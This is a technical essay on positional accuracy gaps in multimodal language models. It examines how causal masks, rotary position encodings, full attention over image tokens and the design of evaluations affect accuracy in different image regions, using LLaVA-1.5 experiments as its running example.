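# Do full attention over image tokens, two-dimensional rotary encodings or resamplers remove accuracy gaps between image regions?

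## How an image becomes a sequence, and where position can matter

Multimodal language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Many of them name an object correctly in one part of an image but get it wrong in another. The *positional accuracy gap* is the difference in a model's accuracy when the same content appears in different regions of an image.

Researchers have mostly attributed accuracy gaps between image regions to two features that these models inherit from text-only ones. The language model processes the pieces of an image row by row, and earlier pieces can't draw on later ones. It also numbers the pieces as if they were words in a sentence. Several designs change one or both of these features. Whether they close the gap depends on how it arises, which is easiest to work out by following one image through a standard model.

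### From picture to tokens

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open model that serves as a convenient example here. It is old and far from the strongest model available, but its design is simple, and *Beyond Sequential Distance* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) still describes the LLaVA way of joining images to text as the mainstream one. LLaVA-1.5 has a vision encoder, a language model called Vicuna, and a *connector*, the module that carries the encoder's output into the language model.

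The encoder is a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It cuts a 336 by 336 pixel image into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. It turns each patch into a vector and adds a learned vector for the patch's position in the grid. The resulting vectors then pass through the encoder's 24 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026), which mix them by attention, an operation that updates each vector with a weighted sum of information from others. Every patch can attend to every other patch, so at this stage no patch comes before or after another.

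The connector is a small two-layer network that converts each of the 576 vectors to the size of Vicuna's word vectors. The resulting vectors, called *image tokens*, represent image patches in the language model's input. According to *Imp* (2024), LLaVA-1.5 then places the flattened image features and the question's word vectors in one sequence, from which the language model generates the answer token by token.

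Flattening a grid into a sequence requires an order, and the usual one is *raster order*: left to right, top to bottom. The patch in row $r$ and column $c$ gets the number $24(r-1)+c$. Patch 1 is the top left corner, patch 24 ends the top row, patch 25 starts the second row, and patch 576 is the bottom right corner. The question begins at 577. (Real prompts usually have some text before the image too. That shifts every number equally and leaves the differences between them alone.)

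Raster order somewhat distorts the distances between patches. Patches side by side are 1 apart in the sequence and patches one above the other are 24 apart, while patches 24 and 25, at opposite edges of the image, are adjacent. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, point out that this scatters the patches of a single object. But the scattering is about the same everywhere. An object three patches wide and three tall takes up three runs of three tokens, with starts 24 apart, whether it is at the top or the bottom of the image. This could make recognition harder in general without favouring any region. A regional gap needs a cause that varies with the patch's place in the image or in the sequence.

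### The causal mask

The first candidate is the *causal mask*, the rule that a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Language models use it because they generate text from left to right. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, write the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ as

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(a_{i,j})}{\sum_{\ell \le i} \exp(a_{i,\ell})} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \qquad \alpha_{i,j} = 0 \quad \text{for } j > i,$$

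where $a_{i,j}$ is a raw score for the pair.

On the 24 by 24 grid, patch 1 can attend only to itself. Patch 300 is in row 13, column 12, next to the centre of the image. It can attend to itself, the eleven patches on its left and the twelve complete rows above it, but not to the patches on its right or the rows below. Patch 576 can attend to the whole image.

The mask is less limiting than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the encoder has already mixed information across all the patches, so even patch 1 reaches Vicuna with some information about the rest of the picture, and the mask limits only further mixing inside Vicuna. Second, the question comes after the image, so the question tokens can attend to every patch. If the mask hurts accuracy in some region, it must do so indirectly, through its effect on the image tokens that the question tokens draw on.

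It isn't obvious which region should suffer. The natural guess is the top of the image, since patches there get the least context. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, give a reason to expect the opposite. They treat the mask as a directed graph and follow the paths along which information travels from layer to layer. From the second layer on, a token attends to vectors that already contain earlier tokens, so early tokens reach later ones by many more paths. Under a causal mask, they prove, the share of any token's context that comes from token $j$ after $t$ layers is at most

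$$C\,(1-(j-1)\epsilon)^t \quad \text{for } j > 1,$$

with $C$ and $\epsilon$ constants between 0 and 1. In the limit the first token supplies everything.

They also analyse a prefix mask, under which every token can attend to all of the first $K$ tokens. The context then converges on those $K$ tokens jointly. Each of them keeps a share above some positive lower bound, but the theorem does not guarantee that the shares are equal.

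I would rely on these theorems only for the direction of an effect. They cover stacks of single-head attention layers with no position encoding and nothing between the layers, in the limit of infinite depth, whereas Vicuna-7B has 32 layers and many other components. They do show that the mask can favor both ends of the image, by giving patches at the bottom more context and patches at the top more influence.

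### Rotary position embedding and its decay bound

The mask fixes which tokens a token may attend to. Distance enters through *rotary position embedding*, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced. Attention computes a query vector $q$ from the token that attends and a key vector $k$ from the token it attends to, and their dot product gives the raw score. RoPE splits both vectors into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a token at position $m$, the $j$-th pair turns by the angle $m\theta_j$, so that a pair with the coordinates $(x, y)$ becomes

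$$(x\cos m\theta_j - y\sin m\theta_j,\;\; y\cos m\theta_j + x\sin m\theta_j), \qquad \theta_j = 10000^{-2(j-1)/d}, \quad j = 1, \dots, d/2,$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. Early pairs spin fast and late pairs slowly.

Write $R_m$ for all these rotations together. Transposing a rotation reverses it, so for a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ the score is

$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_m^\top R_n k = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k .$$

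The result depends on the two positions only through their difference. EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings* explains geometrically that shifting both tokens by the same amount rotates both vectors equally, so the angle between them doesn't change. In the running example, the first question token is 1 step from patch 576, 277 steps from patch 300 and 576 steps from patch 1. These distances grow equally with each later token in the question and answer, so patch 1, in the top left corner, stays 575 steps farther away than patch 576, in the bottom right.

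Su and colleagues also claimed that attention weakens with distance, a property they called *long-term decay*. Their argument treats each pair of coordinates as one complex number. Let $h_j$ be the product of the query's $j$-th number with the conjugate of the key's (and $h_{d/2+1} = 0$), and let $S_j = \sum_{l=1}^{j} e^{i(m-n)\theta_l}$. The score is the real part of $\sum_j h_j e^{i(m-n)\theta_j}$, and rearranging that sum gives

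$$\left|\sum_{j=1}^{d/2} h_j e^{i(m-n)\theta_j}\right| \;\le\; \max_j |h_{j+1}-h_j| \;\sum_{j=1}^{d/2} |S_j| .$$

The first factor on the right depends on what the two tokens contain, and the second depends only on the distance between them. Each $S_j$ is a sum of $j$ arrows of length one. At distance zero the arrows all point the same way, so $|S_j| = j$. At larger distances they point in different directions and partly cancel. In a plot by Su and colleagues, the average of $|S_j|$ falls as the distance grows.

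This is only an upper bound on the score, so a score well below it can rise with distance even as the bound falls. The bound also limits the score's absolute size, so it pushes large negative scores towards zero as well as large positive ones, and a distant token with a strongly negative score would gain attention.

Barbero and colleagues argue that the bound does not mean attention scores always decay with distance. They prove that for any query and any chosen distance, there is a key whose attention peaks at exactly that distance. They also prove that when queries and keys are independent random Gaussian vectors, the expected score is zero at every distance, so it does not decay. The decay does appear when all entries of both vectors are equal. People tend to plot this case, but the queries and keys in trained models don't resemble it.

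They found that the largest query and key components in Gemma 7B, a text model from Google, were in the slowest pairs. With vectors of 128 dimensions, a common size, the formula above gives a turn of less than four degrees for the slowest pair between patch 1 and patch 576 of an image, and less than a quarter turn for 22 of the 64 pairs. A model that relies mainly on those pairs could attend to the top left corner about as easily as to the bottom right.

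Two other studies of text models are consistent with this. In the 125-million-parameter Llama models trained for *HoPE* (2024), scores averaged over layers and heads followed a U-shape over distance rather than declining steadily. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) find in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* that fast pairs add fluctuations that average out near zero, while slow pairs barely change from one position to the next. Changing the distance alone can then reverse which of two keys scores higher, which is a different failure from scores fading with distance.

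Chen and colleagues nonetheless write that growing distance strictly reduces attention, which doesn't follow from the inequality. They did find that the share of attention going to the image dropped sharply as they put more text between the image and a question, though they grant that part of this is dilution, since the same total is spread over more tokens. Xing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, mapped attention from question tokens to image tokens in a model of the LLaVA type. With RoPE, attention faded from the lower right of the image to the upper left, and without RoPE they saw no such fading. So a particular trained model may well give distant patches little attention, but this depends on its learned weights and has to be measured.

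### Three routes from location to accuracy

Location could affect accuracy through *context*, which is how many other patches a patch can attend to inside the language model, or through *distance*, which is how far the patch is from the question. The *encoder and training data* could also favour some regions before the sequence order has any effect.

The effects of context and distance are hard to separate in a standard model. Patch number $p$ can attend to $p$ image tokens, including itself, and lies $577-p$ steps from the first question token, so the two numbers always add up to 577. Even a detailed map of accuracy by region therefore cannot separate their effects, and reversing the scan order changes both at once. Separating them requires a design that changes one while holding the other fixed.

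There is evidence that the encoder supplies location information. When Li and colleagues projected the learned position vectors of LLaVA-1.5-7B's encoder onto a plane, the vectors fell into distinct rows and columns. Image tokens can therefore carry their location into Vicuna regardless of the position numbers Vicuna assigns them, and training could teach the model to favor some locations. The training data are a more speculative cause. People tend to photograph things near the middle of the frame, so a model may get more practice there.

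A result from Xing and colleagues suggests that accuracy depends on more than an object's distance from the question. They pasted the same cropped objects at different places on a template and asked whether each object was present. Accuracy was lower in the bottom row than in the row just above it under both normal and reversed scanning, although normal raster order puts the bottom row closest to the question.

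### What each design should change

The table lists the predicted effect of each family of designs on each route, based only on the designs' architecture. These predictions still need to be tested against the evidence.

| Design | Context | Distance to the question | Encoder and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention among image tokens (every image token can attend to every other) | Equal for all patches | Unchanged | Unchanged |
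| Two-dimensional rotary encodings (separate rotations for row and column) | Unchanged | Smaller spread, still unequal | Unchanged |
| Schemes that even out distances | Unchanged, unless the scheme also alters the mask | Shorter or more even | Unchanged |
| Resamplers (a fixed number of learned queries replace the patches with new tokens) | No fixed link to location | No fixed link to location | Encoder unchanged; the learned queries may add preferences |
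| Cross-attention designs (text tokens read image features through separate layers) | Route absent | Route absent, unless those layers encode position | Unchanged |

The entry for two-dimensional encodings assumes that the language model uses them, and it depends on which coordinates the text gets. MRoPE, the multimodal version of RoPE, gives each token a time, a row and a column. The top left corner is still the farthest from the question, but by far fewer steps than with one-dimensional positions.

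The distance schemes differ considerably. Xing and colleagues number the patches in rings from the border inwards, which puts the centre of the image nearest to the text and the border farthest from it. This could move an accuracy gap to another region without closing it. They also change the mask so that central patches attend to outer ones, which would make an improvement hard to attribute to distance alone. Chen and colleagues hold the text's position fixed whenever it attends to the image, so its distance from the image doesn't grow as the answer gets longer. The patches still have different coordinates, however, so this does little to even out distance between regions.

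None of the five designs in the table is meant to correct the encoder or the training data. If those are the main cause of the accuracy gap between image regions, a model could use any of the designs and still have most of the gap.

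## Measuring the gap, and what it looks like in a causal raster-order model

The cleanest way to test these predictions is to move an object around the image while keeping its size, the background and the question fixed, so that any difference in accuracy must come from the object's position. The object can be a crop from a photograph, a coloured shape or a printed digit. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025), for instance, moves one picture through the nine cells of a composite image and checks whether the answer stays the same.

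Sorting an existing benchmark's questions by the location of the relevant object is easier and uses real photographs, but the resulting groups differ in much more than location. In *CIVET*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) note that relevant objects in ordinary photo collections tend to be central, that some answers are more common than others, and that nobody controls the number of distractors and partly hidden objects in a scene. They also found that halving an object's width and height lowered accuracy in most cases.

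Differences in object size can produce an accuracy gap between regions even if location itself has no effect on the model's accuracy. Suppose a model recognises 90% of large objects and 60% of small ones, wherever they are. If 80% of the objects in the middle of the photographs are large, against 30% of those near the top, the model will score 84% in the middle and 69% at the top, a gap of 15 points.

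*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), a study of centre bias in CLIP and related encoders, uses both methods. Its natural-image test treats "on" relations as the central group, because the main object in these images is usually near the middle, and "left of", "right of" and "under" as the off-centre group. A model that merely understands "on" better than "left of" would therefore appear to have a centre bias. Only the synthetic test, GRID, can show that location itself matters, because it places a single object of fixed size in either the central cell or an outer cell of a blank canvas.

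The images in these controlled tests are unnatural, because an object on a blank canvas lacks the surroundings that normally help to identify it. The tests are good evidence of whether location affects accuracy and where accuracy drops, but weaker evidence of how many points a model loses on everyday photographs.

### The paste experiment

Xing and colleagues ran the most informative controlled test of token order. They wanted to know whether RoPE's long-term decay causes hallucination, and went on to propose the concentric ordering of patches. They trained two models on the LLaVA recipe using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the language model's original weights unchanged. One model received the patches in raster order. The other received them in reverse, from the bottom right corner to the top left, which put the top left patch next to the question. Each model was tested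 with the same order it was trained on.

Xing and colleagues took 3,000 annotated objects from the 2014 validation set of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled boxes around the objects. They cut each object out along its box, pasted it onto a grey template at each of 144 positions, and asked whether there was "a/an {object} in this image", which made 432,000 questions per model. The correct answer was always yes. They then counted the correct answers out of 3,000 at each position.

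| Model | Lowest total | Highest total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raster order | 1,013 (33.8%), top left | 1,563 (52.1%) | 18.3 points |
| Reversed order | 1,091 (36.4%), bottom right | 1,489 (49.6%) | 13.3 points |

The raster model did worse when the object was in the upper part of the template, and the reversed model did worse when it was in the lower part. The two models used the same recipe but different image-token orders, so token order affects where this kind of model succeeds. A fixed preference in the encoder or the training data can't explain why the weak region moved.

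If order were the only cause of the gap, the reversed model's accuracy map would be the raster model's map rotated 180 degrees. The extremes come fairly close to that. Accuracy on the patch read first was 33.8% in the raster model (top left) and 36.4% in the reversed model (bottom right). The difference of 2.6 points, which is small compared with an 18-point gap, is a rough estimate of how much easier the bottom right corner is for reasons unrelated to order, assuming the effects of order and other causes add up.

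The dip in the bottom row doesn't fit this account well, because token order alone should make that row the raster model's best. Its totals were only about 1,150 to 1,330, or 38% to 44%, and even its best cell was nearly 8 points below the best cell on the template. Something other than token order must be lowering accuracy along that edge. The encoder may represent border patches less well, or the training photographs may rarely have a whole object there, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

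Xing and colleagues conclude that RoPE's long-term decay affects hallucination, but the causal mask could have produced the same result, because reversing the order changes distance and context together. In both models, the corner read first was the worst place for an object, which counts against the idea that early patches benefit overall from having more paths to influence later tokens.

Rizzoli and colleagues found a similar gradient with different material. They placed each of 72 simple objects (four shapes in six colours and three kinds of sheen) in every cell of a 9 by 9 grid. LLaVA-NeXT 13B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, named the shape correctly 83% and 90% of the time in the two top corners, and 100% of the time in almost every cell of the lower part. The 7B version was also worst in the top corners. They suggest that these models tend to attend more to the last image tokens. That's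 plausible, but they didn't test a model with the order reversed, so the encoder and the training data remain possible causes here.

The same model gave a different map when asked about sheen. Accuracy reached 81% near the centre and fell to 45% towards the corners, no better than guessing between two options. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested 21 models on images that varied an object's position, scale, orientation and surroundings, reports higher accuracy at the edges than at the centre. So reading patches in raster order does not make the same region weak in every task. A comparison between two designs has to use the same objects and the same question for both, because the effect of a different task could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the gap.

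### Range, variance and per-item consistency

Let $A_r$ be a model's accuracy when the content is in region $r$, with $R$ regions in all and a mean accuracy of $\bar{A}$. The two usual summaries of the gap are

$$\text{range} = \max_r A_r - \min_r A_r, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} (A_r - \bar{A})^2 .$$

The range is easy to understand but depends on only two regions. The variance uses all of them, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as accuracy. Fan and colleagues subtract the standard deviation from 1 to get a consistency score, where 1 means the variations made no difference.

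Neither the range nor the variance shows which regions are weak. If a design moved the weak region from the top of the image to the bottom but left it just as weak, both numbers would stay the same. The raster and reversed models come close to this case, so a claim that a design removes the gap needs accuracies by region as well as a summary number.

Measures of the gap also need to be read alongside mean accuracy, because a model that is nearly always wrong or nearly always right has little room to vary. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 named only 5.6% of objects correctly when their position varied, yet it received a robustness score of 95.5 out of 100. That score also counts how similar the outputs are to one another, and a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

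Some of any measured gap is noise. If a model answers $n$ independent questions in a region and gets a share $p$ of them right, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

For the raster model's top left corner, $p = 0.338$ and $n = 3{,}000$, so the standard error is 0.0086, or about 0.9 points. The best cell's standard error is also about 0.9 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent accuracies is then $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 1.3$ points. The observed difference of 18.3 points is 14 times this standard error, and the bottom row's shortfall of nearly 8 points is about 6 times it.

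The two cells contain the same 3,000 objects, so their accuracies aren't independent. The standard error of the difference depends on how many objects the model got right in one cell and wrong in the other. We can't calculate that number from the totals, but we can bound it, which puts the standard error between 0.7 and 1.7 points. The gap is far too large to be noise, even at the upper bound.

The range between the best and worst cells also grows with the number of cells, even when location has no effect. With 144 cells and a standard error of 0.9 points in each, noise alone would produce a range of about 5 points, which is still well below 18. Noise produces a larger range in smaller tests. Each cell in the grid used by Rizzoli and colleagues holds 72 objects. LLaVA-NeXT 13B averaged 64% on sheen, which gives a standard error of 5.7 points per cell and an expected range of about 27 points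 by chance across 81 independent cells. The observed range was 36. The better evidence for a real effect in that case is that the high scores clustered near the centre and the low ones towards the corners, a pattern chance would not produce.

All these errors reflect the choice of test objects and leave out the variation between training runs, which matters a great deal when comparing two designs. Xing and colleagues gave no error bars and compared only one model for each order. Training variation is unlikely to explain an 18-point gap that reverses when the order changes, but it might well explain a 5-point difference between their two ranges.

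*Per-item consistency* is the share of items that get the same answer wherever they appear. It can reveal differences that regional accuracies hide, since a model can be equally accurate in two regions but fail on different objects in each. The raster model got 1,563 objects right in its best cell and 1,013 in its top left corner, so at least 550 objects must have gone from right to wrong. As many as 2,576 could have changed, if no object was right in both places.

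In a related test on prompts with several images, *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenFlamingo's accuracy on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, ranged from 30% to 38% depending on the order of the images. GPT-4o was more accurate, but its predictions were still inconsistent about 25% of the time. Consistency is therefore worth measuring, although a model can get a perfect consistency score by giving every item the same answer.

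### Misses and false alarms

Each wrong answer in Xing and colleagues' experiment was a *miss*, in which the model denied the presence of an object that had been pasted into the image. They call these errors hallucination, which most people would take to mean a *false alarm*, in which the model asserts an object that is absent. *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2023) reserves "object hallucination" for answers that include a non-existent object when the truth is "none" or "nobody". It classes other wrong answers, which would include all those in the paste experiment, as incorrectness.

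The distinction matters because a model's rate of correct yes answers, its *hit rate*, depends on two things. One is how well it can tell present objects from absent ones. The other is how much evidence it needs before it says yes. *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013), a paper on human perception, explains the trade-off: an observer who adopts a stricter criterion raises fewer false alarms but also scores fewer hits. Signal detection theory separates the two with the formulas

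$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate and $z$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. A larger $d'$ means better discrimination, and a negative $c$ means a preference for yes. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies these formulas to models that judge whether two photographs show the same animal. Since $z$ is infinite at 0 and 1, it replaces each rate $x/n$ with $(x+0.5)/(n+1)$.

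The raster model's hit rate was 52.1% in its best cell and 33.8% in the top left corner. If its false-alarm rate was 5% in both cases, $d'$ falls from 1.70 to 1.23, and the model is worse at recognising objects in the corner. If the false-alarm rate was instead 5% with an object in the best cell and 1.7% with an object in the corner, $d'$ is 1.70 in both, and the model only has a higher threshold for answering yes when the object is in the corner. These false-alarm rates are hypothetical, because the experiment had no questions about absent objects. The second possibility is plausible, since even in its best cell the model answered no for nearly half of the objects present.

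An even map of hit rates also doesn't show that a design works. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) tested a model called MultiModal-GPT that answered yes to 99.97% of one set of questions. It said yes for every object that was present, but its overall accuracy was 50.03%. In a paste experiment, such a model would score close to 100% everywhere and have almost no positional gap, even if it ignored the image.

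That result comes from POPE, a benchmark that many claims about hallucination rely on. It consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" According to *RePOPE* (2025), the most common version uses 500 COCO images. It has three sets of questions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen: at random, by how frequent they are in the whole collection, or by how often they appear alongside the objects in the picture. Each set has six questions per image, three with the answer yes and three with the answer no, for a total of 1,500 of each.

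POPE therefore covers both misses and false alarms, but only for the image as a whole. One could sort its present objects by region, with all the confounds of natural photographs, but its absent objects have no location. A design that scores higher on POPE may have fewer false alarms, better recognition everywhere, or a smaller regional gap, and one can't tell which from the score.

### Looking for false alarms by region

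An object the model invents has no position in the image, so it can't be moved around as a pasted object can. One way to get a false-alarm rate for each region is to paste a cat at each position and ask about a dog. This shows whether the location of a real object affects how readily the model reports a different, absent one. The test would be easy to add to the paste experiment and would give every cell a false-alarm rate to compare with its hit rate.

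Another is to name the region in the question, as in "Is there a dog in the top left of the image?" The image and the absent object stay fixed, and only the named region changes. This is closer to what people would mean by a regional hallucination, but it also tests whether the model knows where the top left is. When Rizzoli and colleagues asked models which of nine sections held an object, LLaVA-NeXT 13B was right 47% of the time, and the best model 62%. (People scored 73% on a smaller set, so the borders between sections are partly subjective.) A model could also tend to say yes to questions containing the word "centre", whatever the image shows. Asking the questions about a blank image would help to detect this.

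The closest published test seems to be in *PVFH-Bench*, by Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026). They paired an object in each of 258 COCO images with a similar-looking one that was absent, such as a newspaper with a magazine. They then asked questions worded as if the absent object were there, using templates for eight spatial relations. Two of these relations concern regions of the image: the left or right side of the frame, and the upper or lower half. The correct response is to point out that the object isn't there.

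Across ten models, five of which were also run in a reasoning mode, average accuracy was 78% when models were asked whether the lookalike was present and 44% when the question presupposed that it was. The form of the question therefore has a large effect on false alarms, so a regional test that uses "where is the magazine?" would give very different false-alarm rates from one that uses "is there a magazine on the left?"

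The main results from Wang and colleagues pool all eight relations, so they don't show whether accuracy differs between image regions. Separating the relations wouldn't settle this either. If the templates came up equally often, each would have about 32 questions, and at 44% accuracy the standard error would be close to 9 points. Reducing it to 1.6 points, roughly the precision needed to compare false alarms with the gaps in the paste experiment, would take about a thousand questions per region.

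## Full attention among image tokens

Full attention among image tokens removes the causal mask within the image but keeps the position numbers unchanged. A standard model ties context to distance, so this design can help test their effects separately, and it may also remedy the accuracy gaps.

### Four masks on a small example

Suppose the input has seven tokens. Tokens 1 to 4 are patches in raster order, tokens 5 and 6 are the question, and token 7 is the answer. Each row of the table lists the tokens that one token may attend to.

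| Token | Causal mask | Full attention among image tokens | Prefix-LM | Modality-mutual attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (patch) | 1 | 1–4 | 1–6 | 1, 5, 6 |
| 2 (patch) | 1–2 | 1–4 | 1–6 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| 3 (patch) | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–6 | 1–3, 5, 6 |
| 4 (patch) | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–6 | 1–6 |
| 5 (question) | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–6 | 1–5 |
| 6 (question) | 1–6 | 1–6 | 1–6 | 1–6 |
| 7 (answer) | 1–7 | 1–7 | 1–7 | 1–7 |

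Under the second mask, token $q$ may attend to token $k$ if $k \le q$ or if both are image tokens (Wu, Kim and Akata, 2026, *From Drop-off to Recovery*). In the example, only patches 1 to 3 gain new patches to attend to, because patch 4 could already attend to the whole image.

A *prefix-LM* goes further by using full attention over the whole input and a causal mask over only the answer. Wu and colleagues give PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter Google model, as an example. Its image patches can attend to the question as well as to each other, and prompt tokens can attend to later prompt tokens.

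*Seeing is Understanding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces *modality-mutual attention*, which lets image tokens attend to the question but keeps the causal mask among the image tokens. Patch 1 can therefore attend to the question but not to patches 2, 3 and 4. Information about those patches can still reach it indirectly, because the question tokens attend to all four patches in the first layer and patch 1 can attend to the question tokens in the second. With 576 patches, though, a question of a dozen tokens can carry only limited information about them.

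Letting image patches attend to the question has two drawbacks. The image tokens then depend on the question, so a model has to recompute them for each new question about the same image. Training on captions can also leak the words the model is supposed to predict. If tokens 5 and 6 were the first words of a caption, a patch could attend to token 6, and token 5 could then get information about token 6 by attending to that patch. Wang and colleagues therefore use the mask only in the second training stage, where the patches can attend to the question but not to the answer.

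Full attention among image tokens has neither problem and adds little computation. Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) use it in LLaViT, the model they present in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*. For an input of 1,024 tokens, 576 of them from the image, they estimate that the language model performs 5,426 billion operations, 1.4% more than the 5,349 billion with a purely causal mask.

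### What the mask changes and what it leaves alone

The 24 by 24 grid of LLaVA-1.5 has 331,776 ordered pairs of patches, counting each patch with itself. The causal mask allows 166,176 of them, about half, and full attention allows all of them. With full attention, patch 1 attends to 576 patches instead of 1, and patch 300 attends to 576 instead of 300. Patch 576 already attends to every patch, so it gains nothing directly. These counts are the same in every layer of the language model.

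Full attention also removes the advantage that *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* predicts for early tokens, because every patch can attend to every other patch.

Full attention among image tokens doesn't change their distance from the question. Under one-dimensional RoPE, the top left corner is still 575 positions farther from the question than the bottom right. If the model is less accurate in the top left corner because the patches there lack context, full attention should close the gap. It should have no effect if distance is the cause, and should narrow the gap without closing it if both causes contribute.

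A language model trained on text under a causal mask attends only to keys at or before the query's position, so the difference $n-m$ in the RoPE score is always zero or negative. Full attention among image tokens introduces positive differences, up to 575. The RoPE formula can handle these, since a positive difference reverses the rotation, but the model's weights were not trained on them. A fair test of the design therefore requires some training with the new mask, rather than just switching it on in a finished model.

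The encoder has already mixed the patches, so it is unclear how much patch-to-patch attention inside the language model matters. Kim and colleagues trained LLaVA-style models in which image tokens received no attention updates in the language model, although text tokens could still attend to them. With Qwen2.5-3B as the language model, the average on two vision-heavy benchmarks fell from 39.3 to 24.9, and the score on POPE fell from 85.8 to 78.6. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the vision-heavy average fell less, from 45.0 to 40.8.

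Attention between image patches is useful, but the larger model still did fairly well without it. Removing all of it lowered the 7B model's score by about four points, so restoring the half that the causal mask blocks probably won't add many points on average, though it could still matter a lot for a few patches.

The models without patch-to-patch attention equalise context as thoroughly as full attention does, since no patch gets any. A map of their accuracy by region, which Kim and colleagues didn't pursue, would show how much of the gap remains when context can't vary, with no need for forward attention.

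### The matched trainings

Wu and colleagues made the most careful comparison of causal and full-attention masks. They followed the LLaVA-1.5 recipe with Vicuna-7B and trained six models, pairing each of three image encoders with each mask. The encoders were CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from pairs of images and text, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. The team first trained the connector on 558,000 captioned images with the language model frozen, then trained both together on 665,000 instruction examples. Each model used the same mask in both stages, and the causal and full-attention versions for each encoder used the same data and other settings.

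Their main measurement was a *linear probe*, a single linear layer that predicts what kind of thing a patch shows from that patch's vector. They froze the trained model, fitted a separate probe to each layer, and tested the probes on ADE20K, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes with every pixel labelled as one of 150 classes. A high score means the class of each patch is easy to predict from its vector. The score is usually given as mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where prediction and label overlap divided by the area that either one covers, calculated for each class and then averaged over the classes.

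In the causal CLIP model, the probes' mIoU was 34.4 at the encoder's output, 33.2 after the connector, and 40.7 at the best layer of the language model. The language model therefore improves the patch vectors, even though it was originally trained on text.

To test whether attention causes the improvement, Wu and colleagues took images in which the probe confused two classes, such as ceiling patches labelled as sky. They then blocked attention from all image tokens to patches of one class. Blocking attention to the patches labelled "sky" made the remaining errors disappear in earlier layers. Blocking attention to the patches correctly labelled "ceiling" left more errors in the middle and late layers. Patches that the model already represents correctly seem to shift the representations of similar patches towards the right class. Under a causal mask, patch 1 cannot attend to any other patch,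 so it cannot be corrected this way.

The difference at the start of the image is large. The next table gives the pixel accuracy of the CLIP models on the first three patches, all in the top left corner. (Wu and colleagues count from zero, so their patch 0 is patch 1 here.)

| Patch | Causal mask | Full attention | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.95% | 76.30% | 14.35 points |
| 2 | 68.51% | 79.33% | 10.82 points |
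| 3 | 70.69% | 79.31% | 8.62 points |

Comparing the same patch under both masks controls for differences in content between parts of a photograph. The top left corner, for example, is often sky, wall or ceiling, which may be easier or harder to classify than the middle. Such differences affect both models equally, so the gain comes from the mask.

The gain fades over later patches. Wu and colleagues plotted the first 50, which cover the top two rows and the start of the third, and concluded that the two masks produce comparable vectors beyond the early positions. Attending to a few dozen patches apparently works nearly as well as attending to all 576, so the causal mask gives patches too little context only at the very start of the sequence.

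This explains why the overall scores barely move for two of the three encoders.

| Encoder | mIoU at encoder output | Best mIoU, causal | Best mIoU, full attention | POPE, causal | POPE, full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.4 | 40.7 | 41.2 | 86.8 | 86.9 |
| DINOv2 | 45.6 | 44.5 | 44.8 | 87.2 | 85.1 |
| SigLIP | 38.7 | 35.4 | 41.3 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

A gain of 14.35 points on one of 576 patches adds only 0.02 points to average pixel accuracy. Even if the first 50 patches gained 5 points each, the average would rise by about 0.4 points.

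SigLIP is the exception. Its mIoU rose by almost 6 points, which is too much to come from a few patches in one corner. Its score peaked at layer 12 and then declined under the causal mask, but kept rising to the last layer with full attention. Wu and colleagues reported accuracy by patch only for CLIP, so their results don't show where in the image SigLIP improved. Some of the improvement may also be due to chance, because each condition had only one training run.

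### Patch vectors and answers

The probe measures how well one can read a patch's class from its vector. Nobody asked the models about an object in the top left corner, so these results don't measure the positional accuracy gap. The effect on answers is probably smaller than the effect on patch 1.

An object usually covers many patches. One that is three patches wide and three tall in the top left corner covers patches 1 to 3, 25 to 27 and 49 to 51. Under the causal mask, patch 25 can attend to the whole top row and patch 49 to the top two rows, so the results above suggest that most of the object's patches have nearly all the context they need. The question tokens can attend to any of the nine patches, and the model could recognise the object from the six in the lower rows.

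The probe may also exaggerate the damage to patch 1. It applies the same linear layer to every patch, so it would fail on a vector that contains the right information in an unusual form. Patch 1's vector could be unusual in this way because it is the only one that never mixes with another patch inside the language model. A probe trained on patch 1 alone would show whether the information is missing or just stored differently.

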